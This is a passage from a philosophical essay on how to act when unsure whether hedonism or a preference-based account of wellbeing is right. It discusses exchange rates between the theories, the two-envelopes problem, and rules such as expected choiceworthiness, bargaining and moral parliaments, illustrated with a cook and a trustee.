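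This kind of dependence changes the rate but doesn't remove it. Suppose a hedon is worth only half as much on the mixed theory as on hedonism, and the rest of the example stays the same. A hedon is then worth 0.5 on the mixed theory and a preference unit is worth 1, so the expected value is 0.4*H* + 0.7*D*, and one preference unit offsets 1.75 hedons instead of 2.8. If a preference unit also loses half its value on the mixed theory, it offsets 3 hedons.

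Tarsney describes another version of Clara for whom the assumption fails more badly. She believes that if hedonism is true, pleasure has value independent of anyone's attitudes. If hedonism is false, she thinks nothing has such value, and morality can consist only in pursuing whatever we happen to care about, including pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Pleasure counts on both theories, but there is no obvious reason to think a hedon is worth the same on each.

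This is a serious problem for comparing pleasure and desire, because a person could easily be torn between them in this way. She might be a hedonist because introspection seems to reveal a real goodness in pleasure, as Sinhababu argues, and think that if introspection is misleading, only what people want matters. She could still have some credence in a mixed theory, but that theory would have to be either realist about value or not, so it would fail to match one of the two theories she wants to connect.

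### Is wellbeing itself the common measure?

Krister Bykvist, who has co-written with MacAskill and Ord, is more optimistic about this case. He accepts that utilitarianism and Kantianism may use notions of value too different to compare. But someone who is unsure only about wellbeing has a single notion of value, goodness for individuals, and is unsure which things have it. Bykvist thinks it surely makes sense to say that hedonism assigns more value to pleasure than preference utilitarianism does, since pleasure is good on the first theory and neutral on the second.

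This comparison makes sense, but it isn't enough for the cook. He can say that pleasure has value on hedonism and none on the preference-based account, and that the reverse is true of satisfied desires that bring no pleasure. He still can't tell whether the meal's advantage on hedonism is larger than the fast's advantage on the preference-based account.

Bykvist's comparison relies on a shared zero. Tarsney also suggests that theories that add up value may share one, because a universe with no pleasures or preferences is worth 0 under both theories. But a shared zero doesn't fix the relative size of their units. The Kelvin and Rankine temperature scales both start at absolute zero, but nobody could work out from this alone that one kelvin is 1.8 degrees Rankine.

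A shared zero is useful if the cook dislikes risk. Suppose the units are already comparable, he finds the two accounts equally likely, and the meal is better by 5 on hedonism while the fast is better by 5 on the preference-based account. The options then have equal expected value, but to compare their risks he needs to know how much each is worth on each account. If the fast is worth 0 on both accounts, it is the safe choice, since the meal could be worth 5 or −5. If the fast is worth 0 on hedonism and 10 on the preference-based account, the meal is the safe choice, because it is worth 5 either way.

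With a second shared point, we could fix the units too. Someone might use an ordinary good life, assuming it is equally good for the person on either account. If it contains 60,000 hedons and 30,000 preference units, a preference unit is worth 2 hedons. But if we chose the life of a gloomy, successful composer, with 20,000 hedons and 40,000 preference units, a preference unit would be worth half a hedon. The ordinary life has more hedons and the composer's has more preference units, so at most one of them can be equally good on both accounts, and we can't tell which from the idea of wellbeing alone.

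Bykvist is right that the uncertainty is about one kind of value. That is a reason to think it makes sense to ask at what rate pleasure trades off against satisfied desire, but it doesn't establish what the rate is.

### Does a common scale exist already?

In 2014, MacAskill proposed that all moral theories could use a single universal scale. He compared value to physical quantities such as mass. We can imagine a world exactly like ours except that everything has twice as much mass, even though any two objects there would compare with each other just as they do here. This suggests that an object's mass is more than its relations to other objects. If options likewise have absolute degrees of value, and different theories assign degrees from the same scale, then there is a fact about how a hedon under hedonism compares with a preference unit under the preference-based account.

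Tarsney objects that the existence of absolute degrees of value wouldn't show that every theory refers to the same ones. He compares an Aristotelian theory of mass with Einstein's. An Aristotelian weighs a small coin at 1 obol, an ancient Greek unit, and a modern physicist measures its mass as 0.72 grams, so we translate 1 obol as 0.72 grams. If they had started with an air-filled balloon, the Aristotelian might have got 1 obol and the physicist 2 grams. We use the coin because it seems natural to suppose that the two theories agree about dense objects. The existence of absolute mass doesn't determine which object to use, and we have no equally natural starting point for comparing pleasure with satisfied desire.

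Andrew Sepielli proposed another approach in 2009 but later gave it up. It uses cases where two theories give the same ratio between gaps in value. Suppose three ways of spending a day contain 0, 1 and 3 hedons, and 0, 2 and 6 preference units. On both theories the second step is twice as large as the first, so we might treat each step as the same size on both theories and conclude that a hedon is worth 2 preference units. But three other days might contain 0, 1 and 3 hedons, and 0, 5 and 15 preference units, which would make a hedon worth 5. MacAskill objected that the proposal leads to inconsistent comparisons like these.

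### Could the uncertain person construct a scale?

Stefan Riedener argues that comparisons between theories depend on the people who are uncertain. On his *constructivist* account, these comparisons result from an ideal deliberation, governed by norms for forming beliefs, about what to do given one's uncertainty. They therefore don't require a scale of value that exists apart from anyone's deliberation.

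Suppose the cook thinks the two accounts equally likely. After careful reflection, he concludes that he should be indifferent between leaving the meal and leaving nothing when the meal is better by 12 hedons on one account and the fast is better by 4 preference units on the other. If he maximises expected value, he is treating a preference unit as worth 3 hedons. He could then apply this rate to cases where he has no clear judgment.

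Jacob Ross had earlier suggested working backwards in a similar way from judgments about what it would be rational to do. Tarsney objects that this doesn't explain *why* a given number of units on one theory equals a given number on another. A constructivist can reply that the deliberation is the explanation. That is a good reply about what makes comparisons true, but it is less helpful to the cook, who wanted a rate so that he could work out what to do and now has to judge what to do in some cases to get the rate. Clear judgments about a few easy cases may be enough, but if he has none, this method can't give him a rate.

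Carr prefers a method in which an agent has credences directly about how much more choiceworthy one option really is than another, so she doesn't need to compare theories. The cook would ask how likely it is that the fast is better by some amount, without first asking which account is right. But his beliefs about those amounts presumably come from his beliefs about pleasure and desire. If he has no idea how the fast's lead on one account compares with the meal's lead on the other, he will struggle to form the credences.

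### The sceptics

Tarsney lists several philosophers who use the problem of intertheoretic comparison to argue against *moral hedging*, which means considering both how likely a theory is to be true and how strong the reasons it gives would be if it were. They include Edward Gracely, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, Ittay Nissan-Rozen, and Brian Hedden. Gustafsson and Torpman would have people act on the theory they find most plausible, which requires no exchange rate.

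Gracely's complaint, as Tarsney describes it, is roughly that it isn't a moral theory's role to tell people what to do if they don't believe it. Tarsney answers that a moral theory is only one part of a person's view of the world. A utilitarian can believe both that the value of an action depends entirely on pleasure and that everyone should maximise expected choiceworthiness, whatever their moral beliefs. Tarsney's answer seems right, but the cook can't use the second belief unless he can work out the expected choiceworthiness of his options.

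In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) offers a counterexample to the claim that we should maximise expected moral value and suggests that the claim fails because it falsely assumes that comparisons between theories are meaningful. According to Tarsney, the underlying idea is that moral value just represents a theory's ranking of options, including risky ones. Decision theorists have shown that a ranking that meets certain conditions can be represented with numbers, but only on an interval scale, so the size of the unit is arbitrary. If the ranking is all there is, then there is no fact about how one theory's unit compares with another's.

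Tarsney replies that classical hedonism starts with amounts of pleasure and derives the ranking of options from them, not the reverse. He adds that the sceptic's reasoning would rule out comparisons between people. It would imply that one person's slow and agonising death isn't a greater harm to him than a mild itch is to someone else, which is very hard to believe.

The reply is stronger for hedonism than for preferences. Pleasures seem to have an intensity that doesn't depend on how anyone ranks them, whereas economists often measure the strength of a preference by what people would choose or pay. Yet preference utilitarians already need to compare the strength of different people's preferences, so they can't accept the sceptic's general principle. They can still hold the narrower doubt that there is an exchange rate between pleasure and satisfied desire.

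MacAskill has pointed out that if an agent has any credence, however small, that the values at stake are incomparable, the expected value of her options is undefined. Tarsney thinks this is a general problem for decision theory, since an agent with no moral uncertainty faces the same difficulty if she thinks an action might lead to infinite good and might also lead to infinite harm. He therefore thinks we should still hedge wherever comparisons are possible. But he doesn't expect a solution for tiny probabilities to let us ignore incomparability when our credence in it is substantial.

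### Two envelopes

Suppose the cook thinks there is a rate but doesn't know what it is. Taking an average, the obvious response, leads to a version of a famous puzzle.

Someone puts an amount of money in one envelope and twice as much in another, and you pick one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain twice as much as yours or half as much. On average, it would then contain 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times as much, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back.

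If the smaller amount is *s*, swapping gains you *s* when you have *s* and loses you *s* when you have 2*s*, so on average you gain nothing. The mistake in the original reasoning was to measure everything in units of "the amount in your envelope", which is *s* in one case and 2*s* in the other. Ignoring uncertainty about a unit, or variation in it, is one of three kinds of mistake that Ackermans (2025) finds in versions of the paradox. The others are formal mistakes, such as equivocation, and the use of an invalid decision rule.

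Now suppose a preference unit is equally likely to be worth 4 hedons or ¼ of a hedon. On average, it seems to be worth (4 + ¼)/2, or 2.125 hedons. But a hedon is then equally likely to be worth ¼ of a preference unit or 4 preference units, so on average it seems to be worth 2.125 preference units, and a unit of each good seems to be worth more than twice as much as a unit of the other.

| What we hold constant | Value of a preference unit | Value of a hedon |
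|---|---|---|
| The value of a hedon | 2.125 hedons | 0.47 preference units |
| The value of a preference unit | 0.47 hedons | 2.125 preference units |

With money, we can remove the puzzle by counting in pounds. Here we would need to know how a hedon on one theory compares with a hedon on the other. Call the two possibilities the high-rate theory and the low-rate theory, and suppose that a hedon is worth *k* times as much on the low-rate theory. If we let it be worth 1 on the high-rate theory, the expected value of a preference unit divided by that of a hedon is

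(4 + *k*/4)/(1 + *k*).

A preference unit is worth 2.125 hedons if *k* is 1 and 0.47 if *k* is 16. We can get any rate between ¼ and 4 by choosing *k*, and neither theory determines which *k* to choose.

This affects the bridge too. Suppose the cook splits his credence of 0.2 in the mixed theory equally between these two rates, and keeps 0.3 in hedonism and 0.5 in the pure preference theory. If he holds the value of a hedon constant and uses the average rate for the pure preference theory, one preference unit offsets 2.975 hedons, and he should respect the fast. If he holds the value of a preference unit constant, it offsets only 0.66 hedons, and he should leave the meal. He can't hold both constant, because their ratio differs between the two mixed theories. As Tarsney notes, the bridge requires consistent exchange rates across the mixed theories.

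### Proposed solutions

Tomasik thinks this puzzle has no solution when the uncertainty is moral. In Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, he considers whether to spare one human or two elephants from pain, using an old estimate that an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human. He gives equal probability to two views, one that counts each animal equally and one that counts each in proportion to its brain size. If helping the human is worth 1, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or ½, which averages 1.25. If helping the elephants is worth 1 instead, helping the human also averages 1.25.

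If the uncertainty were only factual, we could solve the problem. Suppose we knew exactly which brain activity constitutes pleasure and were unsure only how much of it elephants have. We could average the possible amounts because they would share a single measure. Likewise, a convinced hedonist who thinks satisfying a certain desire is equally likely to bring 4 hedons or ¼ of a hedon can expect 2.125 hedons, because the hedon is her only measure of value.

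Multiplying all of a moral view's values by the same positive number doesn't change what that view implies, but it can change the result when we average two views. Tomasik compares creating a happy human with creating two happy elephants. If we weight two views equally, and both value the human at 1 but one values the elephants at ½ and the other at 2, the elephants have the higher expected value, 1.25 to 1. If we multiply the first view's numbers by 1,000, the human has the higher expected value, 500.5 to 251. He would therefore give up on a single expected value and let the two views bargain over resources.

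Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues that we should hold the value of human welfare constant when we compare humans with other animals. We understand the value of welfare through our own experiences, which we value directly, so we can ask how much of the same thing an animal has. Much of the uncertainty that seems moral then becomes uncertainty about facts.

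His argument is plausible for animals, but it's harder to apply to pleasure and desire. A hedonist might say that we should hold pleasure constant because we know its value from experience. A desire theorist would answer that we know just as directly how much we want things, including things that aren't experiences. They disagree about what makes our own lives good, so human welfare can't serve as a neutral measure. St. Jules is usually sceptical about comparisons between different moral views and mostly recommends methods that don't depend on them.

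In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney handles a related problem by treating the choice of what to hold constant as another moral uncertainty. Daniel is unsure whether everyone's wellbeing counts equally or whether benefits to people below some level count twice as much as benefits to those above it. If the second view is true, either the worse off matter more than he thought or the better off matter less. Daniel can give each possibility some credence and calculate from there, because he keeps the value of wellbeing on the equal-weight view fixed.

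The cook could try the same thing by giving equal credence to holding hedons constant and to holding preference units constant. But the result would still depend, though less than before, on which of the two mixed theories he starts from. A preference unit is worth about 0.64 hedons if he keeps the high-rate theory's values fixed, and about 1.55 if he keeps the low-rate theory's values fixed.

He could instead use the geometric mean, which is the square root of 4 × ¼, or 1. This gives the same answer whichever good he holds constant. But it is equivalent to setting *k* at 4 in the formula, and the only apparent reason to do that is that it makes the result symmetrical.

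It may be more honest to accept a range of rates. Carr suggests representing some values as imprecise, much as Chile's latitude is best given as a range from 17 to 56 degrees south. Suppose the cook keeps his original credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 but thinks that, if both goods count, a preference unit is worth between ¼ of a hedon and 4 hedons. By the bridge formula, a preference unit then offsets between 0.35 and 5.6 hedons. The fast's lead of 4 preference units is therefore worth between 1.4 and 22.4 hedons. The meal is ahead by 6 hedons, so some rates favour the meal and others the fast, and he gets no verdict. If the meal were ahead by 30, it would win at every rate in the range. A rough range can therefore be enough when one side has far more at stake, as long as the two goods are comparable at all.

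## How should someone act who is unsure which account is right?

The cook could not use his exchange rates to decide whether to leave the meal, because their range was too wide. But some rules for acting under moral uncertainty don't need an exchange rate, and we can compare them by applying each to the same choice.

A trustee has to spend a large bequest on whatever is best for the beings it affects. She has 0.4 credence in hedonism and 0.6 in a preference-based theory. Option A is to spend everything on digital minds that feel intense pleasure and have no desires that the preference theory counts. Option B is to spend everything on what living people want, which also gives them some pleasure. Option C is to divide the money between the two.

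| Option | Value on hedonism | Value on the preference theory |
|---|---|---|
| A, pure happiness | 1,000 | 0 |
| B, people's desires | 100 | 100 |
| C, divided resources | 900 | 90 |

C is 90% as good as the best option on each theory, but it isn't the best on either.

### Does her uncertainty matter?

Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden would say that the trustee doesn't need a rule, because they hold that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what a person ought to do. On their view, she ought to choose A if hedonism is true and B if the preference theory is true, whatever her credences are. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) note in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that someone can hold this view and still accept that uncertainty about ordinary facts matters. For example, a walker who packs waterproofs when rain is likely has chosen sensibly even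 if the day stays dry.

If one of her two theories is true, this view implies that the trustee shouldn't choose C, since she knows that some other option is better. But people sometimes should choose an option that they know isn't the best. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) discusses a well-known case in which 100 miners are all in one of two flooding shafts, and you don't know which. If you block the shaft they are in, you save everyone, but if you block the other one, everyone drowns, and if you do nothing, ten die. You should do nothing, although you are certain that blocking one of the shafts would be better. C looks reasonable for the same kind of reason, so anyone who rejects it has to explain why moral ignorance is different from ignorance about where the miners are.

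One explanation appeals to blame. A host who unknowingly serves poisoned wine isn't to blame for his guest's death, but a man who kills because he sincerely thinks murder is permissible does seem blameworthy. So perhaps moral ignorance is no excuse. But the trustee wants to know how to act, and even if she were at fault for being unsure, some ways of acting could still be better than others.

Another explanation appeals to motives. Good people care about their friends and about not hurting strangers, and it seems odd to care mainly about doing whatever turns out to be right. Andrew Sepielli has replied in detail to this charge of "fetishism". The charge seems especially weak when the uncertainty is about wellbeing, because the trustee has an ordinary motive: she wants what is good for people but is unsure what that is.

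MacAskill and colleagues call one option more *appropriate* than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same beliefs as the person choosing would prefer it. They think there is still some objection to choosing an option that is in fact right if every theory the trustee finds at all plausible condemns it and permits an alternative. That seems correct, and it means a person's moral beliefs affect how well she chooses, but it leaves open how she should weigh them.

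### Following the favourite theory

The simplest rule is to do whatever is best on the theory with the highest credence. For the trustee this is the preference theory, so she should choose B. A closely related rule is to choose the option that is most likely to be best. A has a 0.4 probability of being best, B has 0.6 and C has 0, so she should choose B under this rule too.

The two rules can disagree when there are more theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a diner, Kira, who has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that permits only the pork pie, 0.3 in one that permits only the linguine with clams, 0.1 in one that permits only the lentil curry, and 0.2 in one that permits anything without pork. Her favourite theory permits only the pie, but the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, with a probability of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

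Both rules are easy to apply and need no exchange rate. But the favourite-theory rule depends on how we divide up theories. Suppose the trustee divides her 0.6 credence equally between a summative preference theory and a global one, and both favour B. Hedonism, at 0.4, is now her favourite theory, so under the rule she should switch to A, although she still thinks B is more likely to be best. Gustafsson and Torpman, who defend the rule, have proposed an account of when two theories count as the same, but their critics dispute it. The favourite-option rule avoids the problem because it adds up her credences in all the theories on which B is best.

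The stronger objection to both rules is that they ignore how much is at stake. They would still favour B if A were worth a billion hedons. A defender could reply that a billion hedons on one theory needn't be a large amount on another, but the problem with choosing B over C is clear without comparing the theories' units. Moving from B to C gives up 10% of the difference between the best and worst options on the preference theory and gains 89% of the corresponding difference on hedonism. A rule that ignores this seems too crude, even for someone who thinks the preference theory more likely.

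### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The most widely defended rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, as the cook did when he used a mixed theory to compare the meal with the fast. If *pᵢ* is the credence in theory *i* and *vᵢ*(*x*) is the value of option *x* on that theory, the option's total is the sum of *pᵢ* × *vᵢ*(*x*) over all the theories. If a hedon is worth one preference unit, the totals are:

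- A: 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 0 = 400
- B: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 100 = 100
- C: 0.4 × 900 + 0.6 × 90 = 414

C wins narrowly, but the result depends on how many preference units a hedon is worth. If it is worth *k* units, the totals are 400*k* for A, 40*k* + 60 for B and 360*k* + 54 for C. A beats C when 40*k* is more than 54, or *k* is more than 1.35. B beats C when 320*k* is less than 6, or *k* is less than about 0.019.

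So the trustee should choose C if a preference unit is worth anywhere between about 0.74 and 53 hedons. She doesn't need an exact exchange rate, which makes the problem of finding one less serious than it first seems. But a rough range isn't always enough. With the cook's range of ¼ to 4 hedons, she could rule out B but couldn't decide between A and C. Many people also object that the rule allows a theory with very low credence to determine the choice if the stakes are high enough according to that theory.

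The main argument for the rule is an analogy with expected utility theory, the standard account of how to act when unsure about facts. Treating moral uncertainty the same way would be simpler. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, thinks the analogy fails in several ways. For example, someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect good and bad luck to average out, but if the trustee chooses A a thousand times and hedonism is false, she will have been wrong every time. This objection is weaker than it may seem, because people also accept expected utility theory for one-off choices, where nothing averages out.

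Lloyd also argues that the analogy leads to a regress. A person may be morally unsure how cautious to be about ordinary risks. If we should treat moral risks the same way, she should be unsure how cautious to be about those too, and then unsure how to handle that further uncertainty. He thinks she can avoid the regress by rejecting the analogy and being certain of some other rule. But she could doubt any rule, including his, so the regress doesn't seem to be a special problem for expected choiceworthiness.

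A different objection, from Kaczmarek and Lloyd's *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options* (2024), is that the rule leaves people too little freedom because it allows more than one option only when options tie. Here, they tie at only two exchange rates.

Newberry and Ord object that the rule rarely favours compromises, and they count it as an advantage of other rules that they look for compromises. C is an unusually good compromise. If it were worth 560 hedons and 52 preference units, it would win only when a hedon was worth between about 0.157 and 0.177 preference units. If it were worth 540 and 48, it would never win. However, a fair coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 550 hedons and 50 preference units. If both theories use expected value to rank risky options, the coin toss is better than the second version of C on both theories, so it isn't clear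 why the trustee should want that compromise.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Without an exchange rate, the trustee could rescale each theory's values until the theories have equal influence, and then maximise expected choiceworthiness. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, a forum post that explains several rules from MacAskill's doctoral thesis, calls this aim the "principle of equal say", which means that one theory should have more influence than another only if it is more likely to be true.

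MacAskill's example compares total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism, which values average wellbeing. If we set a common scale by assuming that the two theories agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism will determine almost every choice about population size, because the stakes in large populations are far higher on that theory. If we instead assume that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will determine almost every choice. Each assumption favors one theory, and neither theory gives us a reason to make either assumption. A one-to-one rate between hedons and preference units is arbitrary in the same way. The trustee's options differ by up to 900 on hedonism but by only 100 on the preference theory, so that rate gives hedonism more influence than the trustee's credence in it justifies, unless there is an independent reason to accept the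 rate.

MacAskill proposes giving every theory's values the same *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. To do this, we divide each theory's values by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. We then weight the results by our credence in each theory.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, rescaled | 666.7 | 402.8 | 2.48 | 0.25 | 2.23 |
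| Preference theory, rescaled | 63.3 | 45.0 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.09 |

The table gives the means and standard deviations before rescaling. Rescaling has the same effect as making a preference unit worth about 9 hedons, and C wins. Equalising the range, the gap between a theory's best and worst options, would also favour C. But variance is a more plausible measure of a theory's overall influence, because it depends on all the options rather than only two.

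However, the trustee may not want each theory to have equal influence over every choice. If hedonism assigned the options values of 10, 1 and 9 instead of 1,000, 100 and 900, the rescaled values would be the same. Hedonism would therefore have as much influence when little is at stake by its standards as when a great deal is. Lloyd makes a related objection, that MacAskill and colleagues' method doesn't always give a theory more influence over choices that are more important by that theory's standards. One response is to measure the variance over all possible options instead of just the available ones. A choice that is minor by hedonism's standards would then have only a small effect on the total. But the trustee would have to know how both theories value an enormous number of options that she will never face.

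### Counting ranks

A theory that only ranks the options has no variance to equalise, so for such theories MacAskill recommends the Borda rule from voting theory. An option's score on a theory is the number of options that are worse on that theory minus the number that are better. We multiply each score by our credence in the theory, then add up each option's results across theories. Hedonism ranks A first, C second and B third, so their scores are 2, 0 and −2. The preference theory reverses this order.

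- A: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.4
- B: 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.4
- C: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0

With three theories, the Borda rule can favour a compromise. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option it beats and loses one for every option that beats it, and the points are weighted by the person's credence in that theory. In MacAskill's example, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She can convict, acquit, or call a retrial, which would probably lead to an acquittal without a riot. She has a credence of 0.35 in a utilitarian theory, which ranks convicting first, then the retrial, then acquitting. She has a credence of 0.34 in a common-sense theory, which ranks the retrial first, then acquitting, then convicting, and 0.31 in a theory of strict duties, which ranks acquitting first, then the retrial, then convicting.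 The retrial wins with 0.68, ahead of acquitting with −0.08 and convicting with −0.6, although convicting is best on the theory she finds most likely.

In the trustee's case, the rule ignores that C is nearly as good as B on the preference theory and far better on hedonism. MacAskill wouldn't recommend it to her if her numbers represent real differences in value. The rule would be more suitable if her 0.6 credence were in a theory of global preferences that only ranked whole lives.

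### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a rule that treats the choice as a negotiation, with an imaginary bargainer for each theory. The rule needs a *disagreement point*, which is the value that each theory would get if the bargainers reached no agreement. The trustee subtracts this from an option's value on each theory, raises each gain to the power of her credence, and multiplies the results:

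(*h* − *d₁*)^0.4 × (*s* − *d₂*)^0.6

Here *h* and *s* are the option's values on hedonism and the preference theory, and *d₁* and *d₂* are the disagreement values, which are the values on each theory if there is no agreement. This is a version of the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose each disagreement value is the worst available on that theory, so *d₁* is 100 hedons and *d₂* is 0 preference units.

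- A: 900^0.4 × 0^0.6 = 0
- B: 0^0.4 × 100^0.6 = 0
- C: 800^0.4 × 90^0.6 ≈ 216

C scores highest, and no lottery over the three options does better. The exchange rate doesn't affect this result, because multiplying all the hedonic values by 10 multiplies every score by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and leaves their order the same. The result is also the same whether the trustee treats the preference theory as one theory with a credence of 0.6 or as two identical theories with credences of 0.3 each, because a gain raised to the power of 0.3 and multiplied by itself equals that gain raised to the power of 0.6.

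The strongest objection is that nobody knows what the disagreement point should be. The theories aren't really negotiating, so there is no fact about what would happen if talks failed. One alternative disagreement point is a lottery in which each theory's chance of being followed equals the trustee's credence in it. The trustee would have a 40% chance of choosing A and a 60% chance of choosing B, for an expected value of 460 hedons and 60 preference units. C is the only one of the three options that is better than the lottery on both theories, so it wins again.

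The disagreement point might instead be the value of doing nothing. Suppose that is 890 hedons and −1,000 preference units, perhaps because the money would go by default to something pleasant that people strongly oppose. This rules out B, which is worse than doing nothing on hedonism. A scores 110^0.4 × 1,000^0.6, or about 414, and C scores 10^0.4 × 1,090^0.6, or about 167. A wins because C is only slightly better than doing nothing on hedonism, which gives hedonism a strong bargaining position.

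Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also worry about what the rule implies for compromises. Suppose the trustee could only divide the money between the projects in A and B, with returns proportional to spending. With each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the rule favours spending 40% on A and 60% on B. But under the rule, a lottery with a 40% chance of spending everything on A and a 60% chance of spending everything on B is equally good. Most people who like to divide their donations wouldn't be just as happy to draw lots, so the rule doesn't capture the caution that makes compromises attractive.

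In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively rank bargaining below at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt view bargaining more favourably in the final paper, published in 2024, and find it neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

### Options that change the result

Several of these rules can give a different result when a new option becomes available, even one that nobody would sensibly choose. Suppose the trustee discovers one more way to spend the money. The table shows the new option's value in hedons and preference units, and the option that each rule then selects. The bargaining rule uses each theory's worst available value as the disagreement point.

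| New option | Favourite theory | Expected choiceworthiness, one to one | Equal variance | Borda | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | C | C | B | C |
| D (899, 89) | B | C | C | C | C |
| E (50, −1,500) | B | C | A | B | A |
| F (−6,000, 101) | F | C | B | F | B |

D is slightly worse than C on both theories, so adding it raises C's Borda score on each, enough for C to overtake B. E is worse than A, B and C on both theories. Adding it makes the preference theory's values much more spread out, so equalising the variances reduces the influence of that theory's differences between A, B and C. It also lowers the disagreement point in the bargaining rule. A then wins under both variance equalisation and bargaining, although nothing about A has changed.

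For cases like E, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the variance or the disagreement point without any option that is worse than some other option on at least one theory and better on none. The trustee would then leave out E, and C would win under both rules.

F is harder to deal with. It is terrible on hedonism, but the remedy keeps it in because it is the best option on the preference theory, by a single unit. Under equal variance and bargaining, making F available changes the trustee's choice from C to B. The favourite-theory and Borda rules favour F because they give little weight to how much is at stake.

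Expected choiceworthiness with a fixed exchange rate avoids all this, because an option's total doesn't depend on what else is available. Anyone who has such a rate therefore has a good reason to prefer this method.

### A parliament and a marketplace

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person who is morally uncertain should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. In the trustee's parliament, 40 delegates represent hedonism and 60 represent the preference theory. If they simply voted, the majority would always win, and here it would choose B. Newberry and Ord therefore propose that the delegates negotiate and vote believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes.

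Without a deal, the delegates would expect the same lottery between A and B that the bargainers expect. Since C is better than that lottery on both theories, all 100 delegates have a reason to vote for it. The trustee then does whatever got the most votes, so she never acts on an option that won by luck. The delegates would object if they knew, but they are imaginary, so she can stipulate that they don't know.

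Lloyd replaces the parliament with a market. He starts from the intuition that someone with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations should give 60% of her donations to global health and 40% to future generations. Maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely supports such a split. Suppose the theories' units are comparable, and each theory assigns 5 units of value to every 1% of her donations that goes to its favoured cause and 1 unit to every 1% that goes to the other. If she gives *h*% to global health, the expected value is 260 + 0.8*h*, which is highest when she gives everything to global health.

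In Lloyd's approach, each theory is represented by an imaginary agent who owns a share of the resources equal to the credence in that theory. The agents may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. If an option can't be divided, each agent gets a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the credence in their theory. The trustee's agents would both prefer C to the lottery, so they would sign a contract to choose C.

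Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a similar theory and show why trade matters. In their example, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is very good and one on which creating anyone is very bad. If she splits her money evenly between fertility treatment and contraception, the two halves cancel out on both theories. Anti-malaria nets are moderately good on both. In their model, splitting the money is worth 0 on each theory and spending it all on nets is worth 3, so the agents representing the two theories agree to the nets.

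These approaches are attractive because they find good compromises without an exchange rate. But they would make no use of one even if we had it. Suppose the trustee learned that each hedon was worth 100 times as much as she had thought. Her agents would still agree on C, because they need only consider what is better or worse on their own theories. Lloyd accepts this result because he denies that theories can be compared. Anyone who thinks such comparisons make sense, even roughly, has a strong reason to reject his approach, since it leaves out important information.

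Majority voting can also produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. Suppose the trustee considers hedonism, a preference-based theory and an objective list theory equally likely to be right, and has to choose among concerts, roads and an observatory. Hedonism ranks concerts first, then roads, then the observatory. The preference theory ranks roads first, then the observatory, then concerts. The objective list theory ranks the observatory first, then concerts, then roads. In votes between two options at a time, concerts beat roads, roads beat the observatory and the observatory beats concerts, each by two to one. Newberry and Ord regard this kind of inconsistency as a major defect of the parliamentary approach.

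### How much to decide at once

The results of bargaining can also depend on whether we treat several choices separately or together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or spend it on reducing the risk of human extinction. She finds a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one equally plausible. On the utilitarian theory, it is slightly better to kill the one and much better to reduce extinction risk. On the common-sense theory, it is slightly better to help the homeless and much worse to kill.

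If Jenny treats the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each under the bargaining rule. With the values in the example, this has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one choice, she can let the two die and spend the money on reducing extinction risk. This follows each theory on the choice that matters more according to that theory, and it has a value of 9 on both.

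This suggests that Jenny should combine as many choices as possible. But nobody can plan every decision of a lifetime at once, and stopping anywhere short of that seems arbitrary. Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty with their parliament and suggest using common sense about when to convene it. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both matters together, so she should, but she can't decide on a plan for her whole life. Their proposal is less arbitrary, though oddly it implies that someone with a better memory or more patience might have to act differently from Jenny even with the same moral beliefs and circumstances.

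### When there is no compromise

The results in these examples depend largely on C being available. Suppose it isn't, the money can't be divided, and the trustee has to choose between pure happiness and people's desires. The favourite-theory and Borda rules still select B. Equalising the variances does too, because with only two options, it makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so the theory with the higher credence always determines the choice. Bargaining from each theory's worst outcome leads to a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B. Lloyd's approach leads to the same lottery because his agents have nothing to trade.

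Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about such lotteries. They discuss a case where someone has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires him to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 0.9 in a theory that forbids it. One of them finds a 10% chance of pushing the man plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to choose whichever option has the best chance of winning the lottery. This avoids the randomness, but for the trustee it gives the same result as the favourite-option rule and is just as insensitive to the stakes.

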